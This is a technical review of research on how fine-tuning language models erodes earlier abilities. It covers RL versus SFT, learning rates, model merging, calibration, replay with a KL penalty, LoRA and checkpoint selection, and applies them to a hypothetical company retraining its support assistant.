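Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of public models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training. They divided well-known benchmarks into about 100 sub-benchmarks, grouped these by subject, and ran each test with at least three random seeds. In the table, a base model has only been pretrained, an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests, and reasoning training means SFT or RL on problems with long worked solutions. The figures are chance-adjusted percentages of items, averaged over subjects, and each range runs from the lowest model to the highest.

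| Training stage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

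Average scores would have hidden much of this. In instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 8.0% of items but gained 8.9%, so its average barely changed.

Losses varied a lot by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had lost 25.3% of items in the group labelled "culture" and 20.6% in "knowledge", but only 5.9% in science and technology. In mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. The labels describe the tasks only loosely, since "culture" consists of two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects. Some of the gains in mathematics probably come from abilities the model already had, because an instruction-tuned model needs less careful prompting than a base model.

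Larger models usually forgot less. In instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 13.0% of items at 3 billion parameters, 10.9% at 7 billion, 8.9% at 14 billion and 8.4% at 32 billion. But the earlier stage that turned Qwen2.5 into a coding model showed no such trend, with losses of 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% at the same four sizes.

The last row of the table is closest to the company's situation, but its results are the least settled. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL, lost 1.3% of items, but it also gained almost nothing, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed it. Two models trained heavily on code reasoning lost 14.9% and 17.7%. OpenMath2, a mathematics model, lost 28.8%, but it may not belong in this row, because its listed maximum possible losses are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor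 that explained the differences. Models trained on a broad mix of data tended to forget less than those trained only on mathematics or code, but these models also differed in their starting points and amounts of data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Some of what is counted as forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected format. The code-reasoning models often put the right answer inside a program or gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues used a second model to extract such answers, which mostly corrected outliers and left the overall trends unchanged. Extraction is right for a knowledge benchmark, but for the support assistant an answer inside code should count as wrong, because no second model will extract it for the customer.

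### Why continual-learning experiments report worse

These losses look mild compared with those reported in research on continual learning, where a model is trained on one task after another. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all decline as instruction tuning proceeds in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and that the larger models decline more. Harmon and colleagues also classify most of the earlier experiments they review as showing "high" forgetting.

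The gap is partly due to inconsistent labels. One of the results the paper rates as high forgetting is a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the scale the paper uses for its own results, forgetting is low below 10% of items, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%, so the same drop would be on the border between low and moderate.

The training also differs. In a typical continual-learning experiment, the later tasks contain little that resembles the earlier ones, whereas developers of public models usually mix many kinds of data. Developers would probably never release a model if fine-tuning had badly damaged its general abilities, so a survey of public models is likely to understate how much ability fine-tuning can destroy.

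The measured loss also depends on the prompt. Palit and colleagues point to earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. Harmon and colleagues tested coding models with a plain chat prompt and then with one that included worked examples, and forgetting looked much larger with the plain prompt. Both figures are correct, but only a test with the prompt that will be used for customers shows the performance they will get.

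### Does specialised data cause the forgetting?

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the narrow subject of the new data causes the loss. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters for legal and medical work, then compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. These covered knowledge and reasoning, default behaviour such as answer length, and the ability to carry out instructions, use tools and keep track of a conversation. All their results are relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

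For the medium-sized models, they replaced the legal training data with the same amount of general instruction data and kept everything else fixed. The general data caused less forgetting of some abilities and more of others. Half of the legal mixture was general data, so they also tried training without that half, and the results were again mixed. They conclude that there is no evidence that domain-specific data inherently causes forgetting. Model size didn't consistently predict forgetting either.

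This result may be compatible with the heavy losses of the narrowly trained code and mathematics models, though the two seem to conflict. Legal training data consist mostly of people's questions and prose answers, and an assistant already answers in prose. A model trained only on code reasoning learns a different way of answering. If the form of the answers matters more than their subject, the engineers' terse diagnoses could do more damage than the legal data did.

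The training in *CapTrack* was also light. Each model's SFT was one pass over 60,000 examples at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The hypothetical company's twenty epochs amount to 1,024,000 examples, about 17 times as many, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would be ten times as high. Finding no effect in a run as light as *CapTrack*'s is therefore weak evidence that a heavier run would have none.

### Mixing the old weights back in

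A popular remedy is model merging, which combines the weights of the old and new models after training. In its simplest form, each merged weight is a weighted average:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\, w_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\, w_{\text{new}}$$

Merging takes little compute and needs no data, but it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 it came from, the merged model forgot 26% to 34% of MMLU items relative to Qwen2.5, depending on the proportions. It often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. Merging an earlier version, OpenThinker, worked somewhat better. At the best proportion tested, the merged model forgot 3.6% of items relative to its starting model and gained 4.6%.

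The distance between the two sets of weights may explain the difference. Harmon and colleagues divided the size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) by the size of the original weights, measured the same way. This ratio was 1.8% for OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3, and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder, where merging also failed. A long run would tend to increase the ratio, so merging may work worst when a developer most wants it. There are too few cases to tell where between 2% and 20% merging starts to fail.

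Even when merging reduces forgetting, it can also reduce what the model learns. Thede and colleagues tried several merging methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and with all of them, keeping more of the old weights meant less forgetting but also less improvement in law. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and found that merging caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT. Across four general benchmarks, merging left Qwen3-4B an average of 15.7 points below its original score, compared with 9.6 for ordinary SFT. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 20.2 and 9.0. They picked the settings for each method by its score on the new task, which may have favoured merged models that forgot more.

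### Losses on shifted inputs

Fine-tuning can preserve accuracy on the kinds of input a validation test covers while reducing it on others. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *CapTrack* scored 0.4% higher than before on a hard version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

The study's largest accuracy losses were on multilingual tests, where SFT on the legal data cut the Llama models' results by up to 29.4% but left the Gemma models largely unaffected. Thede and colleagues use WinoGrande and HellaSwag to test for domain shift, and losses there under SFT were smaller, from 1.9% for Gemma to 6.3% for Llama. Both are ordinary common-sense benchmarks, so they only roughly represent the shifts that a particular product will face. The company would learn more by rewriting its own support questions with typos, in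 other languages or with a pasted log, and running both models on each version.

Averaging over benchmarks can hide such losses, just as averaging over items does. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train models that handle both images and text, each on a single new domain. In the worst case, a model reached 99.8% accuracy on questions from medical books while its score on one of ten other benchmarks fell by 67.4%. Scores on other benchmarks rose in the same runs, so the averages stayed roughly flat.

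They propose reporting a worst-*k* curve, which gives the average change over the *k* benchmarks that suffered most. Suppose a model's scores on four benchmarks change by −60%, 0%, +20% and +40%. The overall average is zero, but the worst-1, worst-2 and worst-3 values are −60%, −30% and about −13%. The curve ends at the overall average, so it adds information while still reporting that figure. Values at small *k* need careful interpretation, because the worst of many noisy scores will look bad even when the model's abilities haven't changed. The 67.4% figure does not apply to text-only assistants, because four text-only models in the same study forgot far less under RL.

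### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters whenever the handling of an answer depends on the model's confidence, and it can change while accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the company sends an answer straight to the customer if the assistant's confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise passes the question to a person. The reference model and the fine-tuned model both get 1,600 of the 2,000 test questions right, an accuracy of 80%. The reference model has at least 0.7 confidence on 1,500 questions and gets 1,410 of them right, so 90 wrong answers reach customers. The fine-tuned model has at least 0.7 confidence on 1,900 and gets 1,540 of them right, so 360 wrong answers reach customers, four times as many.

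*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that pretrained models are generally well calibrated at next-token prediction and that later training significantly degrades this calibration. The effects of further fine-tuning are more mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, with twelve ways of computing confidence from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers. After SFT, the confidence scores became less useful in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and method, and more useful in 104. About 40% of the changes in each direction were statistically significant, and nothing in the original model predicted the direction of the change.

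That study used the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as answers are discarded from least to most confident. A ratio of 1 means the confidence scores rank the answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means they do no better than discarding at random. Like AUC, the ratio measures only ranking, so it can't show whether the company's fixed threshold of 0.7 still works. It was also unstable, falling by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, so a result from epoch 5 may not hold at epoch 20.

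Developers can also train for calibration. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to report confidence that matched how consistently it answered the same question. Its calibration improved on new questions from the training domains, while its accuracy changed little. The engineers' logs contain no confidence targets, so fine-tuning on them does not train calibration in this way.

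### From public models to a long run on logs

The experiment with invented authors is a closer match for unusual data than most public models are, because pretraining could not have covered those facts. SFT raised both models from about 53% to 83% on the new questions. Their general scores changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | −19.6 | −3.6 |
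| IFEval (following instructions) | −9.4 | −21.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −7.3 | −10.4 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | −9.6 | −9.0 |

Fine-tuning on the same data lowered both models' scores by about nine points on average, but Qwen lost mostly knowledge and Llama mostly the ability to follow instructions. Someone who had seen only the Qwen result would have checked the wrong ability in Llama. A published result may therefore be a better guide to how much another model will lose than to which abilities it will lose.

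Some theory supports the idea that unfamiliar data do more damage. Prashant and colleagues prove that one small training step raises old-task loss by at most an amount roughly proportional to η√*L*, where η is the learning rate and *L* is the loss on the current batch. Unfamiliar text has a high loss, so the limit is higher. A batch with a loss of 4 has twice the limit of a batch with a loss of 1. The actual forgetting may be smaller than the limit, and the proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so a low loss late in a long run offers less protection than the formula suggests.

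*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces forgetting largely to the output weights of tokens that never appear in the new data, and reports that token counts alone can rank datasets by risk for a given base model. Before training, the company could compare the tokens in the engineers' diagnoses, which probably never mention refunds or invoices, with those in good support answers. This would show how much of the assistant's working vocabulary is missing from the new data.

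The code-reasoning models, which lost 15% to 18% of items, are probably the nearest public comparison for a rough planning figure. Twenty epochs on machine logs could well cause a larger loss. These surveys of public models don't show how the loss grows between step 400 and step 4,000, because Harmon and colleagues compared only the start and end of each stage, and Thede and colleagues trained for a single epoch. To find out, the company has to run its 2,000 support questions on several checkpoints from its own run and count the flips at each one.

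## Choosing training settings that preserve earlier abilities

The company can measure how much its assistant has forgotten only after training it, but some settings make severe forgetting less likely. It currently plans to run SFT on the engineers' diagnoses for twenty epochs, with no old data mixed in. It could adjust where the training answers come from, how quickly the weights change, which checkpoint it keeps, and what other data it includes.

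### Training on the model's own answers

Several recent papers recommend on-policy RL over SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model dozens of times on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires calling the right software function with the right inputs. Some runs used SFT and others used GRPO, a popular form of on-policy RL that compares several answers to the same prompt. The researchers varied the learning rate and other settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older benchmarks. As the new task's score rose, scores on the older benchmarks stayed nearly level with RL but dropped with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

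The researchers attribute the difference to the KL divergence on the new task, which predicted how much a model forgot, and they argue that this holds whichever training method is used. Testing this took hundreds of runs, so they used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and trained it further on the digits alone. The network had to name a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so it could solve the task perfectly in many ways. When forgetting on the clothing task was plotted against KL divergence, SFT and RL runs followed the same curve. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

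In the most convincing test, the researchers worked out which correct labels for each image would require the smallest change in the network's probabilities. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. So the damage from SFT depends on how far its example answers are from what the model would have written.

RL tends to stay close to the reference model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose the assistant reads a log from a machine with a full disk. The reference model gives a probability of 0.5 to a correct diagnosis in plain English, 0.1 to the same diagnosis in the engineers' shorthand, and 0.4 to a wrong diagnosis. If both correct versions earn a reward, RL ideally removes the wrong answer and leaves the other two in their original proportion, at 0.83 and 0.17. SFT on the engineers' answers pushes the probability of the shorthand towards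 1. The KL divergence from the new model to the reference model is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats after RL and approaches ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats with SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that real networks don't fully meet, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the new model to the old. However, the divergence from the old model to the new was the best predictor of forgetting, though in the small network the two predicted it almost equally well. RL's advantage also depends on the reward. If the company rewarded only diagnoses in the engineers' shorthand, RL would end up at 2.30 nats too.

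Unlike SFT, RL also learns from wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. A version of RL that used only the model's correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, and an off-policy method that learned from both right and wrong answers behaved much like SFT.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering scores on the other tests.

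They also tested how recently the model must have written the answers it trains on to avoid forgetting. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused heavy forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch and trained on the correct ones, there was little or no forgetting. This would take the company less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

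The KL explanation does not easily account for the failure with the older answers, because the starting model's own correct answers are in theory the nearest possible target and should be safe to train on. The models may have memorised the few samples they saw, which would move them further than the theory assumes. But even the measured divergence did not always rank the runs correctly by how much forgetting they caused. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, its own answers moved it about a third as far as another model's answers did (3.0 against 9.2), yet it lost slightly more of its other abilities (14.0 points against 11.9). Across all their runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Pooling the runs may have weakened the correlation, since divergences reached 1,255 on one arithmetic task but never exceeded 61 on the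 other tasks. KL divergence on the new task is an easily measured warning sign, but it can't replace a test of the old abilities.

### When RL forgets too

In a simulation that used bell curves in place of a language model, Chen and colleagues found that RL also began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the model already produced. Diagnoses of raw logs may well be that far from what the assistant produces now. If the assistant never writes a correct diagnosis, all its answers get the same score and GRPO can't improve it, so the company might need some SFT first in any case.

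Larger models give mixed results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Its score on a reading test rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, but its scores fell on tool use (30.9% to 22.7%), instruction following (66.2% to 59.6%) and correct handling of harmful requests (74.0% to 66.3%). A Gemma model trained on the same data improved at tool use and hardly changed on instruction following or handling of harmful requests.

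They explain this with a simplified model in which RL changes how often the language model picks each of its reasoning strategies. Strategies that work on the training problems become more common everywhere, including on old tasks that need a different one. If so, a small KL divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that the model will still do well on old tasks. SFT did far more damage in their experiments, lowering Qwen's instruction-following score to 22.0%, but they ran it at only one fairly high learning rate.

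### The reply: SFT with gentler settings

That objection applies to much of the research. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that most of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from badly chosen settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task from a later paper by Shenfeld and other co-authors, once with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, and once with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. The second run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier ability. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question.

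They then repeated two of Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with these changes in points:

| New task | Training | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT, original settings | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| MMLU | SFT, gentler settings | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Following instructions | SFT, original settings | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
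| Following instructions | SFT, gentler settings | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Following instructions | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +21.4 | −2.0 |

The original SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of the RL runs. *Retaining by Doing* lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ for all methods at this model size, but the released SFT script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the heavy forgetting with the script's value. On MMLU, SFT at a lower learning rate matched GRPO and showed no forgetting.

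Their main comparison is with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and other co-authors proposed in 2026 as a way to get the benefits of on-policy training from example answers alone. The same model plays two parts. As the student, it sees a prompt and writes its own answer. As the teacher, it sees the prompt together with the example answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next token of what the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

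$$L_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*\* is the example answer and *ŷ* is the student's answer. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. For the company, an engineer's diagnosis would serve as a hint to the teacher, without the student ever having to copy it word for word. Training takes about 1.9 times as much compute as SFT because the student has to generate answers.

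Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for new learning and retention together, on Qwen2.5-7B:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss of earlier ability | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss of earlier ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was about as good as SDFT on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the bar exam. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps a company that can afford only a few runs.

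These results refute the strong claim that SFT forgets because its answers come from outside the model. In several of the settings that had supported the claim, a lower learning rate and smaller batches removed most of the forgetting. On-policy training may still have an advantage. When Joshi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the same two tasks with each method, GRPO lost at most 0.3 points of earlier ability, while gentler SFT lost 2.7 and 3.9 points.

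They also did not rerun the experiments in *RL's Razor*, which are harder to dismiss. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at learning rates down to 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes down to 16, and still found heavy forgetting with almost the same chemistry task, including in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Joshi and colleagues report trouble reproducing the reported extent of SFT forgetting and don't know why. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the company should try gentle SFT first, because it is cheap, and switch to an on-policy method if the losses are still too large. The logs may resemble the bar exam more than the tool-use task, since the assistant has a lot to learn from them.

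Neither side tested anything like the company's twenty epochs. Most runs lasted one or two epochs, and the gentler tool-use run took only about 500 steps. Using batches of 16 instead of 256 would also increase the number of steps, to 6,400 for the company's two epochs and 64,000 for its twenty. Chen and colleagues did run SFT on the model's own answers for ten epochs at a low learning rate, and the model forgot less but never caught up on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low learning rate added little. Forgetting began early in their harsher runs, so stopping those runs sooner would not have prevented it.

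A lower learning rate also has a drawback, because training takes more steps. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower rates reduced forgetting at first, with diminishing returns. Below a certain point, halving the rate only doubled the number of steps, as expected from the steady movement described earlier, whose duration grows as 1/η. It is therefore worth testing a few rates rather than choosing the lowest one the budget allows.

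### Choosing a checkpoint by what it keeps

Whatever the method, someone has to choose among the resulting checkpoints, and the usual practice is to take the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives. Let Δ<sub>L</sub> be the change in the new-task score and Δ<sub>R</sub> the change in the average score on earlier abilities, both relative to the reference model. One rule picks the checkpoint with the largest sum, Δ<sub>L</sub> + Δ<sub>R</sub>. The other sets a forgetting budget ε and picks the largest gain within it:

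$$\max \Delta_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_R \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the reference model gets 30% of log diagnoses right, and the company saves three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Log diagnoses | Support questions | Δ<sub>L</sub> | Δ<sub>R</sub> | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 400 | 58% | 79% | +28 | −1 | 27 |
| Step 1,200 | 66% | 76% | +36 | −4 | 32 |
| Step 4,000 | 70% | 60% | +40 | −20 | 20 |

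Step 1,200 has the best sum, although someone who looked only at the logs would keep step 4,000. Only step 400 stays within a forgetting budget of 2 points. With a budget of 5 points, step 1,200 qualifies too, and it is the better choice because its gain is larger.

The sum weights a point on logs and a point on support questions equally, but they are rarely worth the same. If the company thought a support point was worth three log points, step 400 would score 28 − 3 = 25, step 1,200 would score 36 − 12 = 24, and the choice would change. A forgetting budget is easier to defend because it sets the largest acceptable loss directly, but small changes to the budget can still affect the results. On the bar exam, raising it from 2 to 3 points increased SDFT's best gain from 8.6 points to 18.5, while SFT's stayed at 7.3. The company should therefore fix the budget, ε, before it sees the results,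 or it will be tempted to raise it just enough to allow an option it already prefers.

Choosing the SFT settings for the chemistry task by its score alone, without considering retention, raised that score by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on earlier abilities by another 7.1 points.

A budget for the average loss can also hide a serious loss in one ability. At the settings with the best sum on the bar exam, both methods left MMLU scores almost unchanged but lowered instruction following by about 23 points. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write an answer, but by only 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. The support assistant writes its answers, so MMLU would be a poor substitute for its 2,000-question test. The company would do better to set separate budgets for support questions, refusals and any other ability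 that matters on its own.

The questions used to choose a checkpoint can't also give a fair final score, because the chosen checkpoint's high score on them will be partly luck. Joshi and colleagues split most of their tests into one part for choosing and another for reporting. The company could use 500 of its questions to choose a checkpoint and the other 1,500 to report its score. On 500 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so checking a 2-point budget would require more questions or a more sensitive comparison.

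Joshi and colleagues found good training settings with four runs instead of a full sweep of 21. They start with the smallest batch size and the middle of seven learning rates. If the model loses more than 2 points of earlier ability, they try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. Three runs narrow down the seven rates, and a fourth checks a larger batch. The resulting settings were as good as the full sweep's for chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam the combined score was 2.7 points worse. They also reduced the amount of testing, because three of their nine measures of earlier ability, covering knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choices as all nine.

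They looked for a warning sign in the training run that would reveal severe forgetting without the old tests. The loss on the new task and the distance the weights had moved looked much the same whether or not the model was forgetting badly. They did not report trying the KL divergence on the new task, the obvious next candidate.

### Mixing in old text

Replay mixes earlier data into the new training to try to prevent damage, whereas choosing a checkpoint only limits damage already done. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues tested replay at Apple in about 1,500 runs (*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, 2025), with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and new text from twelve domains. Without replay, the loss on pretraining text rose throughout fine-tuning. When 1% of the training mixture came from the original pretraining data, that loss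 hardly rose, and the models learned the new domain almost as well.

They fitted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with a formula:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

*L*₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* is the number of new tokens, *N* is the number of parameters, and *p* is the share of old data. The other letters are constants fitted for each domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + *Bp* times larger. For code from GitHub, *B* is 1,512 and α is 0.61, so a 1% share of old data is equivalent to making the model 16 times larger and shrinks the middle term by 82%. For Wikipedia text, the same share shrinks it by only about half. Adding more old data does not reduce the constant *E*, which is about 0.05 nats.

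The runs lasted 12,000 steps, three times as long as the company's, which makes this some of the best evidence on long training. However, the formula describes each run at its best checkpoint for the new domain rather than at its end. The researchers also measured only next-token loss on raw text, which can stay low while a model gets worse at following instructions.

Most companies don't have the original pretraining data. Marek and colleagues get around this by having the reference model write the replay text. They keep a frozen copy of it, let it generate text, and add a penalty to the training loss:

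$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

At each step, both models predict each next token in some of the replay text. The penalty is the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities, weighted by λ. In the earlier example about the failed upload, the two models differed by 0.085 nats. With λ = 10, a value the researchers often used, that difference at every token would add 0.85 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct next token in a diagnosis a probability of 0.43. Training therefore favours ways of learning the logs that change the model's predictions on old text very little.

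In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on new-task prompts, where a model has to change in order to learn. The replay penalty measures KL divergence on old kinds of text instead, so it doesn't limit how much the model changes on logs. If the penalty works, the model can diverge a lot on the new task without forgetting much, which makes the warning sign described above less useful.

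To test the penalty on a model that people use, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They prompted the reference model with only the marker that begins every text, and it generated text that resembled pretraining data, including the start of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They also tried substituting data from the published pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

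With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned Verilog but lost some of its earlier abilities. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this forgetting, with either the model's own text or the OLMo text. But training on the OLMo text with ordinary next-token prediction made the model forget more than it did with no replay.

They propose that next-token prediction on someone else's data is a new task, so the model changes both to fit OLMo's training data and to learn Verilog. The KL penalty uses the same text only to compare the model with the reference model, and it penalizes any difference between their predictions. On text that the reference model wrote, the two kinds of training have the same average effect, but next-token prediction is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, while the penalty uses the reference model's full set of probabilities.

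The Apple result came from using the model's own original data, so it doesn't mean that 1% of any general text will work. A company that substitutes a public dataset and trains on it in the ordinary way may make matters worse.

The Verilog experiment measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests, the kind that Joshi and colleagues found to be least affected, so it doesn't show whether the penalty preserves written answers or refusals. Text that resembles pretraining data also contains few customer conversations, but the company could apply the penalty to its own past support questions and the reference model's answers to them. It would have to keep the 2,000 test questions out of this replay set, or the test would no longer measure how the assistant handles questions it hasn't trained on. The penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes, because it discourages changes to wrong answers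 as well as right ones.

### When the model has no room left

Replay can't help if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that sees relatively little text in pretraining leaves some of this capacity unused. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run often train it on thousands of tokens per parameter, which fills the capacity, so anything the model learns later has to overwrite something it already learned.

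The researchers showed this with 6-million-parameter models. They pretrained one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish with no loss in English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and a stronger penalty stopped it from learning. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

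An 8-billion-parameter model would hold 16 to 32 billion bits by this estimate. If each of the company's 51,200 diagnoses had 100 tokens, and each token carried a generous 10 bits of new information, they would total about 51 million bits, or at most 0.3% of that capacity. Even a full model would need to overwrite only a small part of its stored information, so a fall from 80% to 60% on support questions would point to poor settings rather than a lack of capacity. The calculation is rough, and Marek and colleagues did not measure stored information directly. Nearly all their models had fewer than 50 million parameters, and the fragile weights that earlier work found in heavily pretrained models might explain part of the pattern. Still, a company choosing between two base models of equal quality has some reason to prefer the larger one with less pretraining per parameter.

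### LoRA and weight averaging

LoRA has a reputation for limiting forgetting because it trains only a small added set of weights, and there is some evidence for this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model that encodes text but doesn't write it, on several tasks in a row. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. But LoRA also learned less. Despite forgetting more, full fine-tuning ended with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

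LoRA's advantage may again come from the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods across a range of rates. With GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning had the same advantage when Llama 2 7B was trained on mathematics for one epoch. When the methods were compared only at the rate that was best for the new task, LoRA forgot less, as Dan Biderman and others had found in 2024. Full fine-tuning did best with the optimiser used in pretraining. For most current models that is AdamW, a version of Adam, but some developers have switched to the newer Muon, so the company should check which one its model's developers used.

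Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a 205-million-parameter model. However, they used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA.

Many variants of LoRA are presented as improvements on it. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and five related methods. LoRA was the most consistent at limiting forgetting, and a variant called DoRA usually learned slightly more and forgot slightly more. They also reviewed 64 papers that introduced such methods. They could confirm in only seven that the learning rates for both the new method and its main baseline had been chosen from at least three options using separate validation data. Claims that a new variant forgets less than LoRA are therefore doubtful until someone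 has tuned the learning rates of both.

Averaging the old and new weights after training has weaker support than any of these choices, because merging failed in the experiments described earlier when fine-tuning had moved the weights far from their original values.

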